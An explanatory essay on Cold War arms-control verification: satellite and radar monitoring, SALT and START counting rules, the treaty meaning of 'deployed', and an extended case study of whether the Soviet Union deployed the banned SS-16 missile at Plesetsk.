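# Verifying Arms-Control Limits When Monitoring Only Partly Shows What Is Deployed

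## What can one state see of another's weapons from outside?

Arms-control verification is how a party to an agreement limiting weapons checks whether the other party is keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, developed much of the practice from 1972 onwards through a series of agreements on long-range nuclear forces. These agreements mainly cover heavy bombers, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land and can fly more than 5,500 kilometres.

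The bilateral agreements of the 1970s gave neither side the right to send inspectors into the other's territory. Each side relied on satellites, aircraft, ships, and ground stations outside the other's borders. The treaties call these systems national technical means of verification (NTM). The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that both states would operate them even without a treaty, because they supply ordinary military intelligence.

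### Monitoring, verification and the compliance judgement

Suppose a satellite photographs a long canister on a wheeled vehicle at a military base. Analysts record the vehicle's dimensions, the place and the date, and compare the picture with earlier ones. This is monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence of what the other party is doing. Verification uses that evidence to judge whether the other party is keeping the agreement. It starts with an inference, for instance that the canister probably holds a missile of a certain type and that the unit at the base could launch it. The final judgement depends on the agreement's terms, such as whether they forbid deploying this missile or only testing it, and whether a vehicle at a training base counts as deployed. It also depends on whether the state is legally bound at all.

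The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, described three separate steps in *Verification Technologies* (1990). The first is monitoring, the second is judging whether the forces observed comply with the treaty or are ambiguous under it, and the third is deciding what to do. The Congressional Research Service likewise separates the analysis of data from its evaluation, and calls evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Two officials can therefore agree on everything in a photograph and still disagree about whether it shows a violation, and a sharper photograph would not help if they disagree over the meaning of "deploy".

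### What each instrument shows

The capabilities of these systems are secret, so public descriptions should be read with some caution. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University gave a detailed description in *SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper arguing that the United States could verify compliance with the treaty.

Imagery is the most familiar instrument. The paper put the best resolution of American satellite cameras at six inches to one foot from 100 miles up. In 1989 a Soviet general quoted by OTA claimed 20 to 30 centimetres for Soviet satellites. Such resolution is fine enough to count silos and tell one type of aircraft from another. Cloud blocks visible light, and cameras cannot photograph what is under a roof. Infrared cameras work at night but resolve about ten times less detail. Imaging radar on satellites can map the ground through cloud.

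Other radars track missiles in flight. Analysts use the path of a test missile to work out its range and, in part, its size and shape, and radars near the impact area can count the warheads it releases. A line-of-sight radar has to be placed where the missile will rise above its horizon. The United States had used stations in Turkey and Iran to watch launches from the Soviet test ranges, but by mid-1979 it had lost the Iranian ones.

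Telemetry is the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a flight test so that its designers can see how it behaved. Another state can intercept the signal and learn from it too. For example, the fuel flow rate helps analysts calculate the missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the payload it can carry. The testing state can encrypt the signal, and the United States and the Soviet Union came to disagree over this practice.

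Communications intelligence intercepts radio and telephone traffic, which can include orders, schedules and the names of units connected with a missile. Its value depends on how careless people are about what they say over these channels.

What these instruments can detect depends on the stage of a missile's life. Production means manufacture and final assembly. Flight-testing means firing the missile to see whether it works, though SALT II in places used "testing" more broadly, to include research and development. Deployment means placing the missile in operational service with a launcher and a crew. A stored missile is kept apart from any launcher. The table shows what the instruments usually detect at each stage. The communications column is the least certain because so little about communications monitoring is public.

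| Stage | Imagery | Radar | Telemetry interception | Communications intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Plant buildings, power supply, shipments in and out | Exterior of the plant through cloud | Nothing | Possible talk of deliveries and schedules |
| Flight test | Preparations at the range; heat of the exhaust | Path, range, approximate size, warheads released | Fuel flow and other performance data | Radio traffic at the range |
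| Deployment | Silos, submarines in port, launchers in the open | Bases and launchers through cloud | Nothing, unless the crew fires a test | Possible traffic between units and headquarters |
| Storage | Depots and bunkers, rarely their contents | Exterior of the depot through cloud | Nothing | Probably little |

Outside observers learn the most from flight tests and the least from weapons in storage. The Mershon Center paper argued that a covert weapons program would be unlikely to escape notice at every stage. A new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had at least a fair ability to detect covert work at every stage after research. If each of those four stages had an even chance of escaping notice, the chance of all four escaping would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

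The arithmetic assumes that the stages are independent, but a state that hides one well may hide the others well too. It also assumes that the state is developing the weapon from scratch. If the state tested a missile openly before the ban, it has only production and deployment left to conceal, and the same even odds at each stage give it a 25 percent chance of hiding both. This was true of the SS-16, the Soviet missile that SALT II banned by name. The paper's reply was that producing and deploying even an old weapon is conspicuous, which is a good answer for missiles in silos but a much weaker one for missiles carried on trucks.

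### What is easy to count

Satellites can watch a silo being built, and a silo cannot move. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements therefore limited launchers instead of missiles. OTA explains that because large ICBMs were in fixed silos, the number of launchers was a reasonable guide to the number of missiles deployed. Missile submarines are even easier to count because they are too large to hide, they need a visible shipyard and port, and a high proportion of the Soviet fleet was in port at any given time. An observer can calculate the number of launchers by multiplying the number of submarines by the number of launch tubes on each.

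Mobile missiles are hard to monitor from outside because they are designed to be hard for an enemy to find, so that they survive a first strike. They travel in self-sufficient canisters, so they also need much smaller and simpler launch facilities. OTA describes one way to cheat, called "hot bunking", in which illegal launchers take turns with legal ones at the same base. Each satellite image then accurately shows a permitted number of launchers, even though the total exceeds the limit. By the start of 1990, 240 of the Soviet Union's 1,373 ICBMs were mobile.

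Storage raises a similar difficulty, since a picture of a depot reveals little about how many missiles are inside. Warheads are even harder to count, because several can sit under one nose cone without changing how the missile looks from outside. OTA's example is the SS-N-23, a submarine missile that the Soviet Union had apparently tested with as many as ten warheads but that negotiators planned to count as carrying four. A submarine with 16 of these missiles would look the same from outside whether it carried 64 warheads, the declared loading, or 160, the maximum.

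### Deployed and non-deployed launchers

Treaties have given "deployed" different meanings. SALT II's article of definitions covers launchers, bombers and cruise missiles but does not define the verb "deploy" (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The treaty's numerical limits covered arms in storage or under repair as well as operational ones, but exempted launchers used only for testing or training.

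The 1991 START Treaty counted nearly every launcher as containing a missile until its owner eliminated the launcher. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, describes the odd results. Empty silos for the retired Peacekeeper missile still counted as deployed, and one of two submarine missiles stored side by side could count as deployed while the other did not.

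The 2010 New START treaty used "deployed" in its everyday sense, so a deployed launcher was one that contained an ICBM or SLBM. Empty launchers were non-deployed, as were test launchers, silo training launchers and launchers at space-launch sites, even when loaded. When a crew unloaded a submarine's missiles for a long overhaul, its tubes became non-deployed. The tubes still counted towards the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, but the missiles no longer counted towards the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

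The definition is more accurate but harder to check from orbit, because a closed silo looks much the same full or empty. New START therefore required a notification each time a crew loaded or unloaded a missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the parties monitored non-deployed missiles but did not limit their number, and they did not track warheads once crews had removed them from deployed launchers.

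### The two clauses that protect NTM

Remote collection works only if the other side tolerates it. In the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, each party therefore promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification (NTM), and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM. SALT II repeats both promises almost word for word.

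Interference acts on the observer's equipment. Blinding a satellite's camera or jamming a radar would be clear examples, although neither text gives any. Concealment hides what is being observed, as when a crew covers a silo. SALT II was more specific than its predecessor about which concealment was banned. It prohibited shelters over silos where they impeded verification, and measures to hide which missile went with which launcher during tests.

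The concealment ban has two weak points. First, it did not require either side to change its existing construction or assembly practices, so a factory that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. New START also kept exceptions for cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and for environmental shelters, according to a fact sheet from the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010). Second, the ban covers only "deliberate" concealment, which SALT II defined as measures carried out deliberately to hinder verification. A breach therefore depends on intent, which a photograph of a tarpaulin cannot establish.

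### Legal obligations and political commitments

A treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force. SALT II never did, because Article XIX required the two governments to exchange instruments of ratification and they never exchanged them. Both still said they would broadly respect its limits. This was a political commitment, so breaking it would damage trust and invite a response but would not violate a treaty in force. The same evidence could therefore lead to a different judgement about compliance. A government with proof of a forbidden missile could accuse the other side of breaking its promise, but would find it much harder to argue that the missile was illegal.

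Some promises were political rather than legal from the start. Two days before the signing of SALT II, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a written statement about the Backfire, a medium-range bomber outside the treaty's limits. It said the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States and would not build it any faster. Brezhnev confirmed a ceiling of 30 a year, and Carter replied that he considered these commitments essential to the treaty's obligations. In the START negotiations, the two sides again combined legal and political commitments. According to OTA, they planned legal limits on ballistic missiles and bombers, but only "politically binding" annual declarations, with a ceiling of 880, for long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea.

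### The treaties

- SALT I produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive arms, both of 26 May 1972, and a draft text at the Ford Presidential Library gives the Interim Agreement's term as 3 October 1972 to 3 October 1977.
- SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979, would have capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400 and then 2,250 until the end of 1985, but it never entered into force.
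- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, extracts of which appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987), eliminated both countries' intermediate- and shorter-range ground-launched missiles and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.
- START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, limited deployed missiles and their warheads as well as launchers, and was in force from December 1994 to 5 December 2009.
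- New START, which the United States and Russia signed on 8 April 2010, entered into force on 5 February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and expired in February 2026.

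## Did the Soviet Union deploy the banned SS-16 missile?

In January 1984 the US government told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably deployed the SS-16, a truck-mounted ICBM that SALT II banned by name. The government stood by the charge for three years, always with the word "probably". Russian accounts published after the Cold War indicate that two SS-16 regiments went on duty in February 1976 at Plesetsk, a missile test centre in northern Russia. SALT II was not signed until June 1979, so that deployment could not have broken the ban. There is much less evidence on whether any SS-16s were still in service after the signing.

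### The ban and the reason for it

The SS-16 was a three-stage, solid-fuel missile with a single warhead and a range of about 9,000 kilometres. A twelve-wheeled vehicle carried it in a sealed canister, raised the canister and launched the missile. It often appears in American documents as the SS-X-16, where the X stands for "experimental". Its Soviet name was Temp-2S, and its designation in the treaty is RS-14.

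The Soviet Union promised in SALT II not to "produce, test or deploy" the SS-16 ICBM during the treaty's term. John Pike and Jonathan Rich reprinted the clause in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (Federation of American Scientists, 1984), their analysis of the American accusations. A later Federation page on the missile adds that the ban covered production of its third stage, its reentry vehicle (which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere) and the device that aims the reentry vehicle. A protocol to the treaty also barred both sides from deploying mobile launchers for any ICBM. Podvig (2021), in *A note on mobile missiles*, points out that this protocol would have expired at the end of 1981 even if SALT II had entered into force. From 1982, the treaty's other limits therefore allowed a mobile ICBM other than the SS-16.

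The SS-16 was singled out because of another missile, the SS-20, which was essentially the first two stages of the SS-16. The SS-20 had an intermediate range, so the SALT limits did not apply to it. Pike and Rich describe the American worry that in a crisis Soviet crews could quickly turn their SS-20s into ICBMs by adding a third stage. The two missiles also looked alike in the field, so if both had been deployed, American analysts would have found it very difficult to tell them apart. With the SS-16 banned, analysts could assume that any such launcher on a Soviet road belonged to an SS-20.

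The SS-16 and SS-20 also shared much of their ground equipment, as far as analysts could tell. In March 1977 American photo-interpreters compared pictures of both systems in the CIA's *Imagery Analysis of SS-X-16/-20 Activity at Three Deployed SSM Complexes* (1977). They concluded that the launchers, resupply vehicles and van trucks were apparently the same and that only the canister differed. New garages at the SS-20 bases were large enough for either launcher. Even the canister did not always show which missile it was for. The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* describes one that stood in the open at the Bobrovskiy missile depot for about two years from November 1977. Analysts measured it against another missile's canister nearby but still labelled it only "SS-16/-20".

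The ban on testing was the easiest to monitor, and it also mattered militarily. According to Pike and Rich, the third stage had failed repeatedly in tests, and Soviet engineers could not perfect it without further tests. The ban on producing that stage was much harder to check. The ban on deployment fell between the two in difficulty. Compliance depended on what the Soviet Union did with the missiles and launchers it had already built, which the treaty let it keep.

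### What satellites photographed at Plesetsk

The National Photographic Interpretation Center examined satellite pictures for American intelligence agencies. The CIA has released several of its reports on Plesetsk, though censors removed many dates and measurements. The earliest date from the period of the SS-16's flight tests, which ran from March 1972 to April 1976. A CIA report covering June and July 1974 describes camouflage around the test centre that might have been part of the SS-16's development. The CIA's *Probable Winter Field Training Exercise for SS-X-16 Mobile System* (1975) identifies an arrangement of vehicles as a possible "signature" of a field site, a pattern that would help analysts recognise such a site again.

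Between January and April 1975, the Soviet Union built six single-bay garages at each of two old launch sites at Plesetsk. The CIA's 1977 report compares them with the garages then being built at three SS-20 bases. At least five of the garages at those bases had sliding roofs, and the analysts thought missiles could be launched from them in an emergency. None of the twelve at Plesetsk had a sliding roof. The Plesetsk garages were longer and probably made of sheet metal, with windows at the back and a steam pipe, and the Soviet Union used similar buildings elsewhere for ordinary storage. Even so, the analysts had no photographic evidence that the converted sites would serve any missile other than the SS-16.

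The CIA's *Mobile Missile-Related Activity at Plesetsk Missile/Space Test Center SSM, USSR* (September 1980) dates from more than four years after flight-testing ended. It covers two of the converted sites, which the interpreters called mobile ICBM facilities 1 and 2. Substantial numbers of troops occupied both in mid-1979, around the time of the signing. One picture showed eight formations of soldiers and two buses near the main entrance of facility 1. Another showed five formations outside an 11-bay garage at facility 2, with vehicle tracks leading to at least two of the bays. Builders were also replacing old single-storey barracks at facility 1 with larger ones, which suggests that the army expected to stay.

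Soldiers at facility 2 were building what were probably full-size mock-ups of two missile vehicles. The frames stood in line with a mock-up of a van truck that dated from September 1978. Crews at SS-20 bases had similar mock-ups, probably for training, and the analysts thought it natural for Plesetsk to have them too because the SS-16 and SS-20 used the same support vehicles.

Analysts saw camouflage netting or canvas in several places. At a railway siding 6 kilometres south of facility 1, workers had put up a frame covered with netting and banked earth over part of the track, probably so that vehicles could drive up to the wagons. East of facility 2 was an open-sided wooden shelter with canvas hung along it. Vehicle tracks ran up to the shelter and probably through it, but the only vehicle analysts saw nearby was a bus. Across the road was a clearing where five canvas-covered SS-16 vehicles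 had stood in July 1974. The analysts called the concealment during the missile's development unprecedented and thought it was continuing.

The analysts saw no missile launchers at the two facilities. The report explains that they did not find this surprising, because forest covers much of the range, a vehicle under the trees is almost impossible to detect, and Plesetsk is cloudier than the other main Soviet test centres. This is reasonable, but it also means that not seeing a launcher was weak evidence that none was there. If, for illustration, a satellite had a 5 percent chance of catching a launcher in the open on each pass, and the passes were independent, ten passes would all miss a real force about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

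The analysts found "no direct evidence" that the two facilities were operational bases. They thought crews might be training there or checking the reliability of equipment for a mobile ICBM, and added that the Soviet Union might be keeping crews in practice or working out how to use a future mobile missile.

Two short notes from 1984 contain more specific evidence. In February, the CIA's *Mobile Missile Canister/Training Device* (1984) reported a long object in the operations area of facility 1. The enhanced image showed bands around it like those on SS-16 and SS-20 canisters. The analysts could not tell whether it was a real missile canister or a training device, and even a real canister might have been empty. They also wrote that Soviet forces had continuously maintained this facility and three others at Plesetsk since converting them in the mid-1970s, and that all four were believed to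 be connected with the SS-16.

In April, the interpreters reported in the CIA's *Probable SS-16 Mobile Missile Activity* (1984) that someone had cleared four small patches of snow in front of each of two "launch reference positions" at one launch site. These positions are apparently the fixed points where a launcher lines up. A launcher of this kind lowers jacks to the ground to level itself before firing. Crews of the SS-16, the SS-20 and the newer SS-25 all left the same general pattern, but the distance from the front jacks to the centre of the reference position varied with the missile system. Here the distance matched the SS-16, which the note treats as a sign of continued SS-16 activity.

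The measurement is the best evidence in the released reports that the activity involved the SS-16 in particular, but it has weaknesses. The analysts had concluded in 1977 that the SS-16 and the SS-20 apparently used the same launcher, so it is odd that the jacks stood in different places. The longer SS-16 canister may have changed where the vehicle had to park, but the note does not explain the difference, and censors have removed the distances. Melting snow had already blurred two of the four patches at each position. The note also carries a printed warning that it was for briefings, not detailed analysis.

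It also reports that, since 1976, crews had regularly cleared snow from the launch positions at all four facilities, starting by late October and continuing into April. The clearing was meant to let launchers reach those positions throughout the winter.

### An operational force, a training unit or a rehearsal?

This activity had three plausible explanations. The Soviet Union might have kept SS-16 missiles and crews ready to fire. It might have used leftover SS-16 equipment to train crews. Or it might have been preparing for a later mobile missile, which turned out to be the SS-25.

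Most of the observations do little to separate the three, as the SS-20 bases show. Nobody disputed that the SS-20 was operational, yet CIA reports describe wooden vehicle mock-ups, later camouflaged, along a road near an SS-20 base at Drovyanaya. Another CIA report, *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary*, says that soldiers near the same base had put up canvas panels, probably to imitate garages, and were preparing jack imprints for a line of launchers. Operational units train constantly, so signs of training at Plesetsk do not rule out an operational force. They also do not show that there was one, because a unit that existed only to train would look much the same from above.

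| Observation at Plesetsk | SS-16 force on duty | Training with SS-16 equipment | Preparation for a later missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops, new barracks, occupied garages | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Vehicle mock-ups | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Canvas covers and concealment | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Launch positions cleared of snow every winter from 1976 | Fits well | Fits | Possible, but very early for the SS-25 |
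| Jack positions matching the SS-16 launcher in 1984 | Fits | Fits | Counts against it at that site |
| No sliding roofs on the twelve garages in the 1977 report | Counts slightly against it | Fits | Fits |

The jack positions are the main evidence against the third explanation. By 1984 the SS-25 was in flight tests at Plesetsk and had its own launch site there, so crews preparing for it would more naturally have used its launcher. They could have practised on the old vehicle, but that would still have been training with SS-16 equipment. Maintenance of the four sites also began long before the SS-25 first flew in about 1983.

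It is much harder to tell a force on duty from a training unit. The missing sliding roofs are weak evidence for training. According to Podvig, the SS-25, a later missile of the same kind, normally stood on alert in shelters at its base, ready to launch from there, while only about a fifth of the regiments were out on patrol. Crews could not have launched through the fixed roofs at Plesetsk, but they could have driven out to the launch positions, which may be why they kept them clear of snow. However, they would have needed the same positions for practice.

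The answer depends mostly on whether a launcher carried a live missile with a warhead, and whether its crew was under orders to fire it if war came. The September 1980 report mentions "possible" warhead-handling buildings, but none of the released reports describes an actual warhead. Intercepted orders or duty rosters might have answered the question about the crew, but photographs could not, unless they caught something as unusual as a convoy loading warheads.

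### The American finding from 1984 to 1987

President Reagan sent his first report on Soviet compliance to Congress on 23 January 1984. According to the fact sheet published with his message (Reagan Library, 1984), the government could not reach a definitive conclusion on the SS-16 because "the evidence is somewhat ambiguous", but it found that the activities at Plesetsk were "a probable violation".

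The legal finding depended on when the deployment took place. The Soviet Union had signed SALT II, and until 1981 both governments still expected to ratify it. International law bars a state in that position from defeating a treaty's object and purpose, so in the American view a deployment during this period would have broken a legal obligation. After the United States made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify, the same deployment would have broken only a political commitment. The fact sheet contains no estimate of how many missiles were involved and no claim that they were ready to fire.

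Officials had taken a different position shortly before. In a 1982 interview quoted by Pike and Rich, Richard Perle, then an assistant secretary of defense, said that the claim of deployment went beyond the available evidence. On 1 March 1983 Senator James McClure asked whether the Air Force believed that SS-16s were deployed at the Plesetsk range. The Defense Department answered in writing that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were "operational" there.

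Ten months later the administration reached its "probable" finding, and the public record does not show what had changed. The two imagery notes from 1984 cannot have been the reason, since they date from the weeks and months after the report. The United States had already had much of the older material, such as the winter snow-clearing, for years. Intercepted communications may have played a part, but that is speculation. Officials may also have been answering slightly different questions. The Defense Department had denied that the missiles were operational, while the administration later found that "activities" probably violated a ban on deployment. Both statements could be true if a missile counts as deployed once it belongs to a maintained unit with a launcher, even if nobody is on alert. SALT II did not settle whether it does, because the treaty left "deploy" undefined.

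In February 1985 a secret presidential directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), reaffirmed the finding in almost the same words. The directive placed the activity in "the four areas historically associated with the SS-16", which fits the four facilities in the imagery notes. It also dated the political commitment from 1982 instead of 1981 and ordered a study of whether the SS-25 was consistent with the ban on the SS-16.

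By then the government had become much more confident that the SS-25 violated a separate SALT II rule on new types of missile. It called the SS-25 a probable violation in January 1984 and a violation in February 1985, citing two years of flight tests. Each test gave American analysts more data. The Soviet Union was no longer testing the SS-16, so the government had little prospect of getting similar evidence about it.

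On 20 December 1985, the White House issued a second directive with the same title, which again discussed the SS-16. In the released copy, the passage breaks off mid-sentence after citing the February report's statement that the evidence was ambiguous. By March 1987, the government had neither confirmed nor withdrawn the charge. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* that month, Reagan listed four Soviet violations of SALT II without qualification, but wrote separately that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the ban on deploying the SS-16. By then, the United States had stopped observing SALT II, and the report no longer examined SALT issues in its main findings.

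### Critics who thought the finding too weak or too strong

Some in Congress thought the administration was far too cautious. *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (McClure, 1984) listed alleged violations in the Congressional Record on 1 February, nine days after Reagan's report. The second item under SALT II was the "covert deployment of 100 to 200 SS-16 mobile ICBMs" at Plesetsk. The list gives no source or caveat for this number, and McClure had received the Defense Department's denial less than a year earlier.

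The upper end of his range is very hard to believe. The Federation of American Scientists' later page cites Western estimates that the Soviet Union had built at most 200 SS-16s by June 1979 and was storing up to 60 of them at Plesetsk. A force of 200 would have needed every missile in the highest stockpile estimate, leaving none for spares or storage, and a launcher for each. The CIA's 1977 report counted thirteen single-bay garages at the converted sites, one of them little more than a roof. Soviet builders kept working after 1976 and the forest could have hidden some vehicles, so a force of several dozen is conceivable, but nothing in the released imagery suggests 100 or more.

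In March 1984, by contrast, Pike and Rich argued that the evidence was too meagre to include the SS-16 in the compliance report at all. They said Plesetsk had a warehouse of missiles left over from the test programme, probably nearer 40 than 200, and a few mobile launchers. SALT II allowed the Soviet Union to keep both. They took the administration's argument to be that the missiles counted as deployed because crews could quickly take them out of the warehouse and load them. They replied that the United States also kept obsolete missiles in storage, that the SS-16 had performed badly in tests, and that a missile untested for so long had little operational readiness.

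Their point about storage is good. If a stored missile counted as deployed whenever a launcher was nearby, "deployed" would describe almost any missile that had not been destroyed. They were also right that the official statements of 1982 and 1983 were hard to reconcile with the 1984 finding.

But Pike and Rich did not have the classified pictures, which fit badly with mere storage. Storing a few dozen old missiles does not require Soviet crews to occupy and maintain four separate facilities, or to clear launch positions every winter for eight years. Pike and Rich also identified the launchers as an older type known in the West as the Scrooge, whereas the photo-interpreters had seen a vehicle that served only the SS-16 and the SS-20. They got some dates slightly wrong too, writing for example that the missile had gone untested since 1975, when its last test was in April 1976. None of this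 proves that the missiles were on duty, but the administration had more evidence than its critics could see.

Pike and Rich suggested that the two governments' agreed procedures for verifiably dismantling launchers could have been applied to the Soviet Union's leftover SS-16 launchers. They doubted that this was worth the trouble, partly because Moscow might have asked the United States to destroy surplus missiles in return.

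### What later Russian accounts add

The events in the Russian accounts begin before the American dispute. According to Missilery.info, a Russian website on missile history available in a rough English translation, the first two SS-16 regiments went on combat duty at Plesetsk on 21 February 1976, commanded by L. F. Firsov and V. V. Runov. The Federation of American Scientists gives the same date and number of regiments, also from Russian sources. This agreement lends the claim some support, but both accounts may have drawn on the same few Russian books.

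The imagery offers some independent support for the claim about February 1976. Missilery.info puts the eventual total at seven regiments, apparently with six launchers each. In 1975 Soviet builders had put up six single-bay garages at each of two sites at Plesetsk, the number that two regiments of that size would need. The match could be a coincidence, since the analysts were not certain what the garages were for.

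The claim of seven regiments is less well supported. It would mean 42 launchers, but the American analysts identified only four SS-16 facilities at Plesetsk. Several regiments might have shared a facility, and 42 is close to the Western estimate that up to 50 missiles could have been deployed there by mid-1978. However, Missilery.info gives no dates or locations for the other five regiments.

The sources also disagree over whether the Soviet armed forces ever formally accepted the missile. Missilery.info says that they adopted it for service after the tests. The Russian sources behind the Federation of American Scientists' page say that it never entered the operational inventory, and a wiki entry, *Temp-2S, 15Ž42, RS-14, SS-16 Sinner*, gives a date for combat duty but says that the missile never won approval for service. These last two accounts can be partly reconciled, because formal acceptance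 is an administrative decision and a regiment can stand on alert with a weapon that has not yet received it. For the treaty, the regiment's status would matter more, because SS-16s on alert would be a concern whether or not they had been formally accepted.

Sources also disagree about the number of tests. The Federation of American Scientists reports 26 launches by the end of 1974 and a final failure in April 1976, while Missilery.info reports 35 launches by December 1974. A table in the CIA's *SS-X-16 Missile Canisters Plesetsk Missile/Space Test Center SSM, USSR*, which analysts compiled after July 1975, runs to a 30th launch. This fits well with 26 launches by the end of 1974 and a few more afterwards, but is hard to reconcile with 35 by the same date unless the Americans missed several launches or the Russian figure is a total for the whole programme.

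The discrepancy is a reason to treat Missilery.info with care, though it has no direct bearing on the ban. The page's section on testing is another reason, because it describes the export and combat use of an anti-aircraft missile called Strela-1 instead of the SS-16. The page also reports that the Soviet Union deployed 50 to 100 SS-16s near Plesetsk between 1978 and 1985, but it attributes this to data published in the United States, so the figure is not Russian confirmation of the American charge.

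The case for a violation after June 1979 depends on one claim in these accounts. According to Missilery.info, the Soviet Union took the SS-16 off combat duty in 1986 as a result of SALT II, and then eliminated it. If this is correct, SS-16 units stayed on duty for about seven years after the signing, and the American suspicion was justified. But the website cites no document for the date and does not give the number of launchers on duty in any of those years.

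The Federation of American Scientists gives a somewhat different account. In a table, it reports that the missile became operational in February 1976 and that something "halted in 1977", which could mean that the regiments stood down or only that no more of them formed. It also reports that all the supporting equipment had left the sites by 1985. Both accounts fit the American pictures of troops in 1979 and launcher marks in 1984, because equipment that left in 1985 or 1986 would still have been there when the satellites passed over.

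By the end of the 1980s the SS-16 was evidently gone. Podvig translated an undated Soviet note on mobile missiles, probably from around 1990, which he found among Vitalii Kataev's papers at the Hoover Institution. He identifies all 243 road-mobile ICBMs then in service as SS-25s. This is good evidence that the Soviet Union had retired the SS-16, but it doesn't show when it did so.

Even proof that the regiments stayed on duty would have left room for a legal argument. The Soviet Union had promised it "will not" deploy the missile, but the clause had no provision for missiles already in service. Pike and Rich took the ban to mean that Moscow had cancelled the weapon before deploying it. But if two regiments had been on duty since 1976, a Soviet lawyer could have claimed that keeping them there was not a new deployment. The United States would have replied that a ban on deployment makes little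 sense if it lets an existing force remain. A dated order taking the regiments off duty would show whether the two governments ever needed to have this argument, but none of these accounts quotes one.

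## How are limits written so that they can be checked from outside?

SALT II banned "deployment" of the SS-16, and the United States could not tell from photographs whether the activity at Plesetsk counted as deployment. Drafters can avoid some such disputes by limiting something visible instead of the hidden thing that worries them. One way is a counting rule, which assigns a number to a visible object, such as a launcher, regardless of what it contains. Drafters can also require visible differences between weapons, ban a whole class of them, or restrict where a state may build. All of these make a breach easier to see, but they also change what the agreement limits.

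### Counting launchers

SALT II counted launchers, assuming that each held one missile. A state could have evaded the limit by keeping extra missiles near its silos and reloading after a first launch. The treaty (text at the American Presidency Project) therefore forbade storing more than one ICBM per launcher at a launch site. It also forbade developing rapid-reload systems, or bringing more ICBMs into the area than deployment, maintenance, training and replacement normally required. These rules were much harder to check than the number of launchers, because satellites could not see into depots and the two sides could disagree about what was normal.

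Negotiators also had to decide when a new weapon began to count, and they chose moments that satellites could observe. A submarine's launchers counted once the submarine began sea trials, and a bomber counted once it left the building where it was assembled. A state could therefore keep nearly finished weapons indoors without exceeding its limit. The treaty's only check on this was a promise not to build more at once than a normal construction schedule allowed.

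### Missiles tested with multiple warheads

Some missiles carry multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Observers can't tell from a closed silo whether its missile has MIRVs, but they can tell from a flight test. Analysts can count the warheads by radar. They can also infer the number from the movements of the "bus", the device that aims and releases the warheads, as the Mershon Center paper explains.

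SALT II therefore relied on the test record. If a missile type had ever flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including any that carried only one. Likewise, once a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted, except those used only for testing or training. The treaty allowed each side 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, within a limit of 1,200 that also covered MIRVed missiles on submarines and aircraft.

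The number of warheads on each missile had a similar limit. Neither side could test or deploy an existing ICBM type with more warheads than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979, which meant ten for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the SS-19. A crew could still have rehearsed a larger load by putting the bus through extra release manoeuvres without dropping anything, so the negotiators also capped the number of manoeuvres, whether or not they released a warhead.

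The rule for launchers caused trouble at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields with 180 launchers between them. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that all 180 were of the type the United States associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Intelligence indicated that some held the older SS-11 instead, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said more held non-MIRVed missiles than MIRVed ones.

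The United States could not tell which silos were MIRVed, so it could either accept a Soviet figure or insist on counting them all. SALT II counts every ICBM launcher in the two areas as MIRVed. If the Soviet negotiators were telling the truth, and the mix had not changed by the signing, at least 91 launchers counted as MIRVed when they were not, or 11 percent of the 820 allowed. The rule also gave the Soviet Union no reason not to put SS-19s into all the launchers there, since doing so would not use up any more of its allowance.

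The two sides agreed that launchers for MIRVed missiles would have to look different on the outside from other launchers. The requirement applied only to launchers built, converted or significantly altered after the treaty entered into force, and not to programmes already under way.

### Visible differences on bombers

Bombers are parked in the open, but the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol aircraft. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to see these differences by national technical means, and they had to affect what the aircraft could do. Presumably, repainting an aircraft would not have been enough, but removing its bomb-bay doors and sealing the opening would have been.

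The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers in use as tankers and promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never arrived. The two sides exempted the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, by name in its existing configuration.

The standard was looser for telling existing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. Any external difference was enough, even one that didn't affect the aircraft's function. This is cheaper for the owner, who can add a marking feature without rebuilding the aircraft, but it gives the observer less assurance, because an aircraft without the feature might still be able to carry the missiles. Even a functional change gives little assurance if it can be reversed quickly.

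### Banning a whole class

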